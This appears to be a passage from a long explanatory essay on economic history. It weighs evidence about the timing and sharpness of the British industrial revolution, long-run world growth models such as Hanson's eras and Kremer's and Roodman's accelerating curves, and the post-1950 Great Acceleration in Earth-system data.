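Crafts and Harley also argued that technical progress was largely limited to a few trades. They used a calculation that Deirdre McCloskey had introduced. She multiplied productivity growth in each of several modernised sectors by that sector's share of national production, and estimated agriculture's contribution separately. She subtracted these contributions from productivity growth in the whole economy and assigned the rest to all other trades. The table shows her results for 1780–1860 and the two revisions, in percentage points a year.

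| Sector | McCloskey | Crafts | Harley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Worsteds and woollens | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Iron | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Canals and railways | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Shipping | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Agriculture | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| All other trades | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Whole economy | 1.19 | 0.71 | 0.55 |

Over eighty years, productivity would have grown by a factor of about 2.6 at McCloskey's rate, 1.8 at Crafts's and 1.6 at Harley's. On Crafts's figures, cotton accounted for a quarter of the growth, and the modernised sectors together accounted for nearly three quarters.

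Crafts kept McCloskey's figure for every named sector and lowered only the total, so the whole reduction fell on "all other trades", which dropped from 0.55 to 0.07. The 0.07 is a remainder and doesn't come from any study showing that potteries, breweries and hatters made no progress. If Crafts's national figure were too low by a tenth of a percentage point, the correct remainder would be more than twice as large.

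Estimates of the total differ by much more than that. Charles Feinstein's figures imply productivity growth of 1.3% a year between 1801 and 1830, while Crafts estimated 0.3% for 1780–1831. Counting more inputs leaves less growth to attribute to productivity. When David Greasley and Les Oxley counted workers' skills as a further kind of capital, they found no productivity growth in 1780–1831.

### Regions, exports and small trades

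Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson replied in 1992 that national averages were the wrong place to look for a revolution. When worsted manufacture moved from Norfolk to Yorkshire, for example, life changed in both counties, but a national total combines one county's decline with the other's rise and shows modest growth. Berg and Hudson also complained that the estimates left out glass, pottery, metalworking and chemicals, which all changed greatly, and that many innovating firms were too small and short-lived to leave records. They thought these omissions all lowered the estimates, so the errors would not cancel out.

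They also noted that when Crafts examined industrial output in seven European countries, only Britain and Hungary showed a prolonged rise in trend growth during industrialisation. Germany and Russia did not, despite plenty of other evidence of rapid change in both. If German industrialisation doesn't show up in trend growth, the small change it shows in Britain is weak evidence of continuity.

Temin (1997) used foreign trade to test whether progress had been confined to a few industries. Suppose a worker in any country can make either ten hats or ten yards of cloth a week, and then new machines let British workers make twenty yards. A British worker who makes ten hats now gives up twenty yards of cloth, while a worker elsewhere gives up only ten. Britain therefore gains by exporting cloth and importing hats. So if only cotton and iron had improved, Britain should have stopped exporting most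 other manufactures.

Around 1850 Britain was still exporting linen, cutlery, brassware, earthenware, soap and hats. Goods other than cotton, woollens and iron made up 44% of manufactured exports in the mid-1790s, 28% in the mid-1810s and 36% in the mid-1850s. The early fall is roughly what Crafts and Harley would predict, but the later recovery is not.

Harley and Crafts answered Temin in 2000 with a model of the British economy in which the older industries export more even though their productivity never improves. Britain's fast-growing population had to import food and pay for it with whatever foreigners would buy, and foreign goods were poor substitutes for British ones. Temin's test works best if British and foreign versions of a product are interchangeable. Exports therefore can't show how widespread innovation was, though they make it hard to believe that the other industries didn't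 improve at all.

Even if innovation abruptly changed places such as Lancashire, Britain's national growth would have accelerated slowly because the modern part of the economy was small. Mokyr (2003), in *Long-term Economic growth and the History of Technology*, gives this as the main reason for the country's modest growth before 1830. Suppose a new sector makes up 5% of an economy and grows by 8% a year, while the rest grows by 0.5%. The whole economy grows by about 0.9% in the first year. Thirty years later, the new sector makes up nearly a third of the economy, and the whole economy grows by about 2.8% a year. National growth has tripled, although neither sector's growth rate has changed.

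### What a break test can find

Statisticians have tried to settle the matter by testing for structural breaks, or changes in trend. Pereira (2010), in *Localized or Generalized Growth?*, applied such a test to British industries one at a time. For each possible year, the test compares a trend that changes in that year with one that doesn't. It selects the year in which allowing a change most improves the fit, then checks whether chance could have produced so large an improvement, given how many years were searched.

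Pereira reasoned that if Crafts and Harley were right, only cotton and iron should show a break before 1800. But 13 of the 15 industries in his results had one between 1750 and 1800, nearly all in the last quarter of the century. Growth was faster afterwards in all of them except building and malt. Annual growth rose from 1.7% to 8.1% in iron, from 0.6% to 1.6% in woollen cloth, and only from 1.4% to 1.7% in paper.

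This evidence is less decisive than it looks. The test allows breaks very close to the ends of the data. It put sugar's break in 1797, so the 8.4% annual growth that Pereira reports afterward covers only about three years. He also tested output, not productivity. England's population was growing faster by the late eighteenth century, and more people would buy more cloth and paper even if the industries making them became no more productive.

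The results for 1800–1850 are more mixed, with faster growth after the break in only 16 of 29 industries. Pereira concedes that some of these accelerations may reflect recovery from the Napoleonic Wars. His test can find only one break at a time, so he divided the century in two.

A more basic limitation is that a break test can reject a constant trend without showing that the change was sudden. Suppose productivity growth rises steadily from zero to 1% a year over a century. If we fit two straight lines to the logarithm of productivity, the best fit has a break in year 50, with growth of 0.25% a year before it and 0.75% after. With good enough data, this break will be highly statistically significant, even though growth rose no faster in year 50 than in any other year.

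The date also depends on the data series. In 1994 Crafts and Terence Mills found breaks in British industrial output in 1776 and 1831. Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, found no trend growth in output per person before the 1660s, followed by two accelerations, one before the industrial revolution and one after it. They regard a large rise in the trend growth of industrial output as the revolution's hallmark. The results are consistent because industry can speed up long before it is large enough to affect output per person.

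### Using the plague to measure productivity

Wages are among the few things that historians can follow back to the Middle Ages, but they are a poor guide to technology. When the Black Death killed much of England's population in 1348–49, the survivors had more land each and their wages rose, though nobody had invented anything. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, separate this effect from real improvements in productivity. Their simplest model is

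w = constant + a − αl

Here *w*, *a* and *l* are the logarithms of the real wage, productivity and the number of workers, and α measures how strongly crowding on a fixed amount of land lowers wages. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate α from the changes in wages and population between the 1340s and the 1360s. They skip the 1350s because a 1351 law was meant to hold wages at their pre-plague level. They get 0.70, so halving the population raises wages by about 62% if productivity stays the same.

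With α known, the model gives productivity in any decade from wages and population. Between 1300 and 1450, England's population halved and wages rose. Then the population recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly back to their 1300 levels. This implies that productivity had grown little in between, because otherwise the same number of people would have earned more. After 1630, wages were higher than the earlier relation between wages and population predicted, and the gap kept widening.

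The published estimates are zero productivity growth before 1600, about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. At about half a percent a year, the last figure is in the same range as Crafts's and Harley's. But the size of the second acceleration depends heavily on the model:

| Model | Before 1600 | From 1600 | From 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages and population only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
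| Capital added | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| Capital added, and land may become less important after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

A 2021 draft of the paper put growth at 4% a decade before about 1810 and 18% a decade afterwards. The published version finds a modest break rather than a dramatic one, mainly because in its preferred model much of the growth comes from the declining importance of land.

The date when growth began is firmer, since every version of the model gives 1600 as the most likely year. Even so, the simple model gives only a 59% probability that growth began before the Civil War, which started in 1642, and 73% that it began before 1680. Bouscasse and colleagues fixed the second break at 1810 in advance. Their results therefore show how much faster growth was after 1810, assuming a break in that year, but are not evidence that the change happened then or that it was sudden.

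"Productivity" here also includes anything the model leaves out, such as better institutions, foreign trade and colonial exploitation. If people worked more days a year, as some historians believe, the estimates rise slightly, to 3% and 6% a decade.

Clark's *The Industrial Revolution* describes a much sharper change, with efficiency growth in England rising from near zero to nearly 1% a year within about fifty years of 1800. He calls this "the blink of an eye" in the long history of humanity, which is fair on that timescale. But Clark's long series, built from wages, rents and returns on capital, shows productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues found an error in one version of the series that created a false drop of about a fifth around 1550. They estimate that productivity roughly doubled between 1500 and 1850, with two centuries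 of slow growth between stagnation and industrial growth.

### When land stopped mattering so much

Before the industrial revolution, people got most of their energy from land, which supplied pasture for horses, food for workers and wood for fires. In the preferred model of Bouscasse and colleagues, 1% more land would have raised output by 0.54% before 1760 but by only 0.29% in 1860. They infer this from rents. Labour and capital grew enormously after 1760, and if land had remained as important, landlords could have charged far more than they did.

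The Industrial Revolution was a regime change, because wages rose when the old relation between population and wages implied they would fall. An economist in 1760 who knew that relation, and correctly predicted that England's population would triple by 1860, would have forecast a fall in wages of about 40% if he expected productivity to keep growing by 2% a decade. Even if he had foreseen the faster productivity growth after 1810, he would still have forecast a fall of more than a quarter.

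In the model with a fixed role for land, productivity growth of 16% a decade explains the same wages. Bouscasse and colleagues say the choice between the two descriptions depends on how detailed a model one wants. But under either description the economist's forecast fails badly, because in 1760 he had no reason to expect productivity to grow by 16% a decade or land to lose half its importance.

The start date of this change is less certain. The data on capital start in 1760, and the model holds the role of land constant until then. Coal's share of energy use in England and Wales suggests an earlier start, as it rose from about 11% in 1560 to 50% in 1700, 79% in 1800 and 92% in 1850.

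### How much was due to steam?

Coal supplied half the country's energy before Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712. Households, brewers, salt-makers and glassmakers burned it for heat. Steam therefore can't have started the move away from land, although Bouscasse and colleagues treat it as the main cause of land's decline after 1760.

Steam also spread slowly. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but in 1800 British industry still got 120,000 horsepower from water and 35,000 from steam. The two were equal in 1830, at 165,000 each, and by 1870 steam supplied about 2 million horsepower and water 230,000. One reason for the slow spread was the cost of fuel. Newcomen's engine burned about 30 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour, Watt's burned 12.5, and mid-nineteenth-century engines burned about 5.

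In 2004 Crafts estimated how much steam had added to the growth of output per worker. He calculated the effect of installing more engines by multiplying the growth of steam power per worker by the share of national income that went to the engines' owners. Between 1760 and 1800, steam power per worker grew by 4.3% a year, but the owners' share was only about 0.1%, so the additional engines added about 0.004 percentage points a year to growth. Including improvements to the engines, steam added about 0.01 points a year before 1800, 0.02 from 1800 to 1830, and 0.29 from 1830 to 1860. Railways accounted for 0.20 of those 0.29 points.

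So steam had almost no direct effect on growth during the classic period of the industrial revolution. The calculation may understate its indirect effect, because it values an engine by what its owner earned. In 1800 more than a third of Britain's steam power was in coal mines, where engines pumped out water so miners could dig deeper. By 1850 coal supplied about 75 times as much energy as firewood had in 1700, and England's woodlands could not have replaced it. Cheap pumping may have mattered far more to the economy than the mine owners' profits suggest, but Crafts's figures don't measure that effect.

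No other machine is a more likely sole cause. Cotton spinning made the largest contribution to productivity growth before 1830, a quarter of the total, but that contribution came from several inventions, and many early mills ran on water power.

### Growth that did not peter out

Mokyr accepts that growth was slow but still considers the Industrial Revolution a watershed. Earlier societies had also produced clusters of important inventions, including those of the fifteenth century, but each time progress soon slowed. If the same had happened after 1800, he suggests, Britain would have switched from wool to cotton, made cheap wrought iron, put stationary steam engines in its mines and mills, and gone little further.

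A second wave of inventions came after about 1820. It included the self-acting spinning mule (1825), the hot blast for iron furnaces (1829) and the telegraph. Growth in income per person rose to about 1.1% a year after 1830, though only about a third of that came from higher productivity.

Mokyr's explanation is that people increasingly understood why their techniques worked. Someone who finds a technique by luck can do little to improve it, because he doesn't know which changes are worth trying. Mokyr describes the world before 1750 as one of "iron-making without metallurgy" and "farming without soil science". As people learned more about nature, they could refine inventions more easily, and the inventions in turn led them to new questions about nature. Engineers built high-pressure steam engines, for example, decades before anyone could explain their advantage. When the theory of heat explained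 it around 1850, engineers put much more effort into developing these engines.

Mokyr compares the point at which this feedback became self-sustaining to a phase transition, after which the old parameters no longer hold. Such a transition may not look dramatic at the time. Suppose a first wave of ten inventions leads to later waves, each 5% smaller than the one before. Two waves later there are nine inventions, and twenty waves later there are fewer than four. If each wave is instead 5% larger, there are eleven inventions after two waves and about 27 after twenty. An observer after two waves would struggle to tell nine from eleven, although one process is dying out and the other is growing.

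The weakness of this claim is that we can only tell afterwards whether growth persisted. Song China and the Dutch Republic both had long periods of growth that eventually faded. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that populations before industrialisation took more than a century to recover half of their losses from plague. Wages could therefore stay high for generations before population growth brought them back down, so two centuries of slow growth after 1600 did not prove that England had escaped this pattern. No one has measured Mokyr's feedback directly either, and some growth models explain the same acceleration with a single process that runs through all of history, without a transition.

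The evidence for a regime change is therefore stronger for land than for knowledge, because we can see the old relation fail in rents and wages. Mokyr's account is better at explaining why growth continued after the first inventions had spread, but only if we apply it to more than one country. British productivity grew by only about 0.1% a year between 1873 and 1913, after adjusting for better education. By then, chemists in Germany and electrical engineers in the United States were leading the next wave of invention.

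## Does economic growth since prehistory show separate eras or one accelerating curve?

British records support estimates of growth only back to the thirteenth century, so they can show at most one great acceleration. To compare industrialisation with the adoption of farming, economists use figures for the whole world over ten thousand years or more. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, notes that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas the earliest doublings perhaps took millennia. Growth has sped up enormously, but economists disagree about whether it did so in a few separate steps or along one continuous curve.

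For most of this period, the output figures are little more than population figures. In 1998 Brad De Long published a series going back to one million BC, using existing population estimates and inferring income per person from population growth. Most people lived near subsistence, so early output rises and falls with population. In an essay for Open Philanthropy, Roodman explains that better ways to grow wheat or raise sheep ultimately led to more people, with little or no improvement in how they lived.

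### Hanson's eras

The economist Robin Hanson divides history into eras, each with its own constant doubling time. The table shows his fit from the May 2000 version of *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998).

| Era | Doubling time of output | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

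To join two eras, Hanson uses the formula

Y = (F^a + I^a)^(1/a)

Here *Y* is world output, *F* and *I* are quantities that grow at the farming and industrial rates, and *a* sets how abruptly growth shifts from the farming rate to the industrial rate. The growth rate of *Y* is a weighted average of the two rates. The weight on the industrial rate follows a logistic curve, like the lorries' share of haulage, and rises faster when *a* is larger.

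Hanson estimates that *a* was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. He therefore calls the first transition sharp and the second smooth. His explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land, while better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied farmers with better tools.

But his numbers imply that the growth rate took about 2,400 years to go from 10% to 90% of the way to the farming rate. The same part of the industrial transition takes about 430 years, from roughly 1806 to 2234. The transition to farming was more than five times as long, and was "sharp" only relative to how slowly the farming economy grew. At the farming rate, the economy would double fewer than three times in 2,400 years, while at the industrial rate it would double nearly seventy times in 430 years.

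Hanson's curve fits the data with an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best single accelerating curve he tried. However, his curve has eight adjustable numbers, while a simple accelerating curve has three. When he fitted the same kind of model only to data up to 1900, it implied that output would grow 22-fold by 2000, but output grew 37-fold.

The model has done worse since. Under the model, output should be growing at about 5.5% a year by 2020, the average of the two eras' rates, because the eras have equal weight by then. Output actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is only 3.7% a year. Hanson's later essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, described the economy as slowly approaching a doubling time of about six years, but world growth has been slower since the 1970s than in the 1950s and 1960s.

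Hanson's best-known inference is about how fast the economy would grow in a fourth era. The economy's doubling time was about 250 times shorter in the farming era than in the hunting era, and about 140 times shorter in the industrial era than in the farming era. Hanson adds a third ratio of about 150, from the growth of the largest animal brains before humans appeared. If the next era speeds up growth by one of these ratios, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

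He is less sure when the next era would begin. If each era multiplied output by about as much as the last, the next one would have begun in 1976 or 1996. Other assumptions give dates between 2067 and 2120.

The forecast is less precise than its three similar ratios make it look. One of the ratios doesn't describe an economy, and the forecast changed a good deal between versions. In June 1998, Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends* put the next doubling time between one month and four years. By December 2000 he was estimating it in days, though he wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" this.

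### More people, more ideas

The rival reading needs no eras. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed that population growth speeds up because more people have more ideas. A simple version of his argument starts with

Y = A × P^α

where *Y* is output, *A* is technology, *P* is population, and α is less than 1 because land is limited.

1. When output per person rises above subsistence, population grows until it has fallen back. In the long run, *Y*/*P* is therefore constant, and *P* rises whenever *A* does.
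2. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can copy it. The growth rate of *A* is therefore proportional to *P*.
3. It follows that the growth rate of *P* is also proportional to *P*. A population twice as large grows twice as fast.

The general form of this kind of growth is

dY/dt = aY^(1+s)

so the growth rate is aY^s. If *s* is 0, growth is exponential. If *s* is greater than 0, the growth rate rises with output, and the solution is

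Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − s × g₀ × t)^(1/s)

where *Y*₀ and *g*₀ are output and its growth rate today. The denominator reaches zero, and output becomes infinite, after 1/(s × g₀) years. At 2% growth, that is 50 years if *s* is 1 and 100 years if *s* is 0.5. With *s* equal to 1, the first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years.

Kremer estimated *s* at about 1.2 from population figures up to 1960. He also used a test that didn't depend on the exact shape of the curve. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island off from the Old World and from one another. If larger populations have more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further by 1500. Kremer's figures fit this prediction. The Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.4 and Australia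 0.03, and the inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out. This is suggestive, but there are only five regions, and they also differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

Roodman improved the statistics by letting random shocks affect later output. If an epidemic delays an invention by a century, everything that depends on the invention comes later too. Using world output since 10,000 BC, he estimates *s* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. His median date for infinite output is 2047, and he puts the chance that output never becomes infinite at about 10⁻⁶⁹. He calculated that chance by assuming the equation is right, so it isn't evidence that the equation will hold.

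### The industrial revolution on a single curve

With *s* at 0.55, each doubling of output takes about 32% less time than the one before, whether in the Bronze Age or the nineteenth century. A plot of the logarithm of output against the logarithm of the years left before the end date is a straight line. Roodman writes that on such a graph the agricultural and industrial revolutions "shrink to gentle undulations". Growth in 1850 was faster than ever before, but on this curve every earlier century also had faster growth than the centuries before it.

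The industrial era would then continue an existing acceleration rather than start a new growth regime, since one equation holds throughout. The table compares a smooth curve, using Roodman's exponent and median end date, with annual growth estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison. The last row uses Roodman's doubling.

| Period | Growth on the smooth curve | Estimated growth |
|---|---|---|
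| 1–1000 | 0.12% | 0.01% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| 1500–1820 | 0.50% | 0.32% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.90% | 0.93% |
| 1870–1913 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| 1950–1973 | 2.1% | 4.9% |
| 1973–2001 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 2000–2019 | 5.0% | 3.7% |

The curve captures the overall acceleration with very few parameters, but its errors come in long runs. Growth was below the curve until 1820, mostly above it until 1973, and below it again in this century. Independent random shocks would rarely produce such a pattern. Roodman's full model, which allows for shocks and for the wearing out of old investments, has a similar difficulty. In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he reports that when he fitted the model only to data up to 1700, it gave roughly a one-in-ten chance of output as high as the world reached in 1820. He concludes that growth may well accelerate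 in episodes.

### Why the curve has to fail

Nothing physical can become infinite, so the equation must stop holding before the date when it reaches infinity. Several such dates have passed or are close. The historian Henry Adams expected technological progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025, as Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable*. Hanson's best accelerating curve reached infinity in 2004. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, but population growth has slowed since the 1960s to about 1% a year. Korotayev suggests reading such a date as an inflection point, after which development slows.

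Output growth has also fallen far below what Roodman's model predicts. The table's good match for 1973–2001 is misleading because growth in the model depends on the size of the economy, and the post-war boom had already pushed output above the model's curve. World output in 2019 was about five times its 1970 level, so growth should have been 5^0.55, or about 2.4, times as fast. Instead, it fell from nearly 5% a year in the decades before 1973 to about 3% in 2019. For output to become infinite in 2047, growth in 2019 would have needed to be about 6.5%.

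The most likely explanation is that people stopped having more children as they got richer. Births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to the United Nations figures that Roodman cites. Extra output therefore no longer leads to the extra people who, in Kremer's loop, would have had extra ideas.

Roodman's own equations show how much this link matters. As technology improves, a given amount of research spending may produce smaller gains. In his illustrative model, where output feeds back into population as well as machines, education and technology, explosive growth remains possible unless each doubling of technology cuts those gains by a factor of more than about 500. American data suggest a factor of about eight, far too little to prevent an explosion. But if population no longer responds to output, the limit falls to about three, and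 a factor of eight is enough to prevent one.

Tom Davidson's *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* makes a similar point about models in which ideas become harder to find. In these models, a constant growth rate requires an exponentially growing population, which is consistent with growth not having risen since about 1880. Growth can still become explosive in these models if more output again leads to more people. Roodman thinks AI is the most plausible cause of a large further rise in output.

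Roodman replies that constant growth is harder to explain than accelerating growth. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, but the standard growth model produces steady growth only if economists assume that some input grows at a constant rate. Population is the natural candidate, yet US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. The last two centuries might therefore be a temporary departure from acceleration. This is a reason to doubt that growth will stay steady, but it could give way to decline rather than renewed acceleration.

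Some economists doubt that modern productivity grows exponentially. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) argues that productivity rises each year by a roughly constant amount rather than a constant percentage. If it starts at 100 and gains 2 a year, its growth rate falls from 2% to 1% by the time it reaches 200. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds further evidence for this across countries and periods.

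Over longer periods, Philippon's model suggests that the yearly gain in productivity increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. These increases mark separate eras, but percentage growth slows within each one. Because the model covers productivity rather than total output, it doesn't rule out an earlier acceleration in output that came from population.

### A break without a change in the rules

Some theorists use a model whose rules never change to explain a sharp break in growth. Oded Galor and David Weil published the best-known example in 2000, as part of what Galor calls unified growth theory. In their model, a larger population produces faster technological progress, and faster progress makes education more valuable. While progress is slow, parents have no reason to pay for schooling, and they spend any extra income on having more children.

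Population meanwhile keeps growing slowly. Eventually progress becomes fast enough for parents to invest in their children's education, which speeds up progress further. The stagnant state then disappears, much as the lower resting point disappears in the equation for a threshold. Parents also begin to have fewer children and spend more on each, so population growth falls and income per person keeps rising. The model can account for stagnation, take-off and falling birth rates with one set of equations.

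In a simpler model that Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott published in 2002, people always know two ways of producing things, one that needs land and one that doesn't. Both improve at constant rates, but the land-free method is at first too inefficient to use. If it starts out costing 1,000 times as much as the other, and this ratio falls by 1% a year, people start using it after nearly seven centuries. Output per person then starts to grow because land no longer limits production, although neither method has begun to improve faster.

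A model fitted to the earlier centuries would make very poor predictions after the switch, so the switch counts as a regime change even though the underlying rules are constant.

Neither model is strong evidence about what happened, because their designers chose assumptions that would reproduce the known pattern of stagnation followed by growth. Hansen and Prescott also do not explain why a method that nobody uses would keep improving.

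### Did farming speed up growth?

Farming took thousands of years to replace hunting and gathering. People in the Near East were cultivating wild cereals by about 9500 BC. In 2006 Ken-ichi Tanno and George Willcox reported that varieties that kept their grain on the stalk until harvest took more than a thousand years to become common. Farming then spread across Europe at an average of about a kilometre a year and reached Britain around 4000 BC. People in several other parts of the world began farming independently, often much later.

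The population figures that Kremer used rise only from 4 million to 5 million between 10,000 BC and 5000 BC, then to 170 million by AD 1. The doubling time falls from about 15,000 years to about 1,000. Hanson's sharp transition around 5000 BC reflects these figures, since he used De Long's series, which relies on the same source. Hanson explains the delay between the start of farming and this transition by noting that farming populations had probably been growing for several millennia before they were large enough to affect the total.

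Farming clearly allowed more people to live on the same land, but whether it permanently raised their rate of growth is less clear. If a field feeds twenty times as many people as the forest it replaced, population can grow twentyfold as farming spreads and then stop growing. Because the spread took millennia, this one-off gain would look like a long period of faster growth. Farming began a new growth era only if farmers also went on to improve their methods, or find new land, faster than foragers had.

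Archaeologists have tried to measure population growth by counting radiocarbon-dated remains, assuming that larger populations leave more of them. In 2013 Stephen Shennan and colleagues found that populations in many parts of Europe boomed after farming arrived and then fell sharply. In 2016 H. Jabran Zahid and colleagues estimated that foragers in Wyoming and Colorado grew in number by about 0.04% a year over several thousand years, close to the rate among early European farmers. Both results are evidence against the idea that farming by itself permanently sped up population growth.

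The foragers' population can't have grown at 0.04% a year throughout prehistory, because 100,000 years at that rate would multiply it by more than 10¹⁷. A warmer climate after the ice age may have helped both foragers and farmers. The radiocarbon method is also open to doubt, since people who settle down may leave more remains even if their numbers don't grow.

### Can the early figures tell the readings apart?

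Garfinkel (2020) argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that most data from before modern times are too poor to show that growth accelerated continuously. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. This also weakens Hanson's date for the farming transition, which depends on the same figures.

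Later estimates are also fragile. In Kremer's figures, population grew by about 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1, when it reached 170 million, and then by 0.061% a year until 1500, when it reached 425 million. But 255 million is also within the range of published estimates for AD 1. With that figure, growth slows slightly instead of accelerating, from about 0.042% a year before AD 1 to 0.034% a year between then and 1500.

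Garfinkel ran a regression on the population figures up to 1700 and estimated *s* at roughly −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, so even taken at face value, the figures can't rule out plain exponential growth. He thinks a single transition around the industrial revolution fits the evidence at least as well as an accelerating curve going back to the first farmers.

Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *s* equals 1, although any value above zero produces acceleration and a finite end date. Paul Christiano, another commenter, accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are very noisy but said this should make us less certain of every interpretation. He thought Hanson's eras fitted the better data after 1500 very badly, because the growth rate rose over several centuries rather than at one point. He also argued that a model with more adjustable parameters should be considered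 less probable before looking at the data.

Garfinkel answered that a messy transition would look much like that too, and that one unusual event makes the growth harder to interpret. After 1500, ships brought maize and potatoes from the Americas to the Old World, where the crops probably fed a large increase in population. In a continuous model, this growth results from a larger economy, but a historian might attribute it to luck.

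They also disagreed about what to believe before looking at the figures. Garfinkel pointed out that industrial societies differ from farming ones in energy, transport, education, law and organised research, so they would naturally grow differently. Christiano replied that a long list of causes makes a sudden change less likely unless something made them all change together. Garfinkel thinks they did change within the same few centuries and that some probably set off others, though he admits that historians' accounts of how this happened are not very satisfying.

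Present evidence clearly shows that growth increased after about 1500, but not that this increase continued a trend from earlier millennia. Roodman notes that even separate eras of growth wouldn't rule out another explosion, because Hanson's eras also lead to one. There is much less reason to expect one if growth instead went through a single transition that is now over.

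## Have technologies moved the Earth system into a new state?

As people multiplied and produced more, they took more land, energy and materials from the planet. The *Earth system* is the planet's air, water, ice, land and living things, together with the flows of energy and matter that connect them. In *Bringing Technology into Social-Ecological Systems Research*, Ahlborg, Ruiz-Mercado and colleagues (2019) argue that researchers should study society, technology and the environment as one coupled system, because technology mediates much of what people do to nature and extends their reach across space and time. They criticize most research on people and ecosystems for leaving out technology, and researchers on technological change for paying too little attention to ecosystems.

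According to *The trajectory of the Anthropocene* (Steffen, Broadgate and colleagues, 2015), the world's catch of wild sea fish stopped growing in the late 1980s because stocks were running out. People went on eating more fish because fish farms made up the difference. Separate studies of the food supply and of wild fish would find steady growth in one and depletion in the other, but they could miss that the farms still depend partly on the sea, because many farmed species eat feed made from wild fish.

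### No agreed line between incremental and transformational

Researchers who study such systems often distinguish transformational from incremental change, but they don't agree on the criteria. Rabitz (2023), in *Technology and Sustainability*, notes that one influential definition of a "transition" to sustainability is a "fundamental transformation", a term that also needs defining. Writers who prefer "transformation" often mean the end of an economy organised around growth. Those who write about "resilience" ask whether a system can absorb a shock and keep the same functions and feedbacks. If a country replaced all its coal plants with solar farms and changed nothing else, it would have made a transition, but not a transformation in the anti-growth sense. A resilience researcher might say that the old system had successfully adapted.

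Rabitz judges how transformative a technology is by the ratio of its impact to the resources needed to use it. The atomic bomb is transformative by this standard because it destroys so much relative to the resources it requires. Solar power is incremental because, in the figures he used, decades of subsidy had not raised its share of the world's electricity above 3%. That share had reached about 7% by 2024, and an incremental technology that keeps growing can eventually replace most of an energy system. Rabitz's ratio measures how much effort a change takes, not how deep the change is.

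*Are We Reaching a Global Societal "Tipping Point"?* describes a tipping point very differently, as a situation in which a society can no longer process information well enough to deal with the consequences of its earlier choices. This may describe some crises well, but nobody has a way to measure it.

Earth scientists use a more measurable standard. They ask whether people have pushed the planet out of the range of conditions found in the Holocene, the fairly stable period that began 11,700 years ago. In 2000 the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen proposed that they had, and that the Earth was in a new epoch, the Anthropocene.

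### The Great Acceleration

Steffen and colleagues plotted 24 series from 1750 to 2010, 12 about human activity and 12 about the Earth system. When they first did this, for a 2004 book, they expected human influence to grow from the start of the industrial revolution, but they did not expect the sharp increase after about 1950, which they later named the Great Acceleration.

World population rose from about 2.5 billion in 1950 to 7.7 billion in 2019, while economic output rose from 8.2 trillion to about 120 trillion dollars at constant prices, according to *Population, Ecological Footprint and the Sustainable Development Goals*. Population thus tripled, and average income rose nearly fivefold. The growth was very uneven. In 2010, the rich countries of the OECD had 18% of the world's people but 74% of its output.

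*The Anthropocene* (Steffen, Crutzen and McNeill, 2007) reports that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose from 270–275 parts per million before industrialisation to about 310 in 1950. By 2010 it had reached about 389. The average rise was therefore about 0.25 parts per million a year between 1800 and 1950, and about 1.3 a year from then until 2010. Carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide are all well above their highest earlier levels in the Holocene, and there is no sign that the ozone layer had thinned as much earlier in that period. Steffen and colleagues conclude that clear evidence of human-driven shifts in how the whole planet works appears only after the middle of the twentieth century.

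The graphs are weaker evidence for a break in 1950 than they look. At least eight of the 24 series, including those for tourism, paper, telephones and sea fishing, have no data before the late 1940s, so we can't use them to check whether growth was slower earlier. Another series, on damage to life on land, comes from a model that uses changes in land use, so it is bound to follow human activity. Steffen and colleagues also acknowledge that the mid-century acceleration is less clear in some of the Earth system graphs. The spread of farmland and cities slowed after about 1950.

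Steady exponential growth can also look like a break on an ordinary graph. In 2009 David Hofmann and two colleagues subtracted a pre-industrial level of 280 parts per million from the carbon dioxide record and found that the excess had doubled about every 30 years since around 1800. The excess rose from 30 parts per million in 1950 to 109 in 2010, a doubling every 32 years. The economy, by contrast, had a real break in trend after 1950, when growth rose in Maddison's figures.

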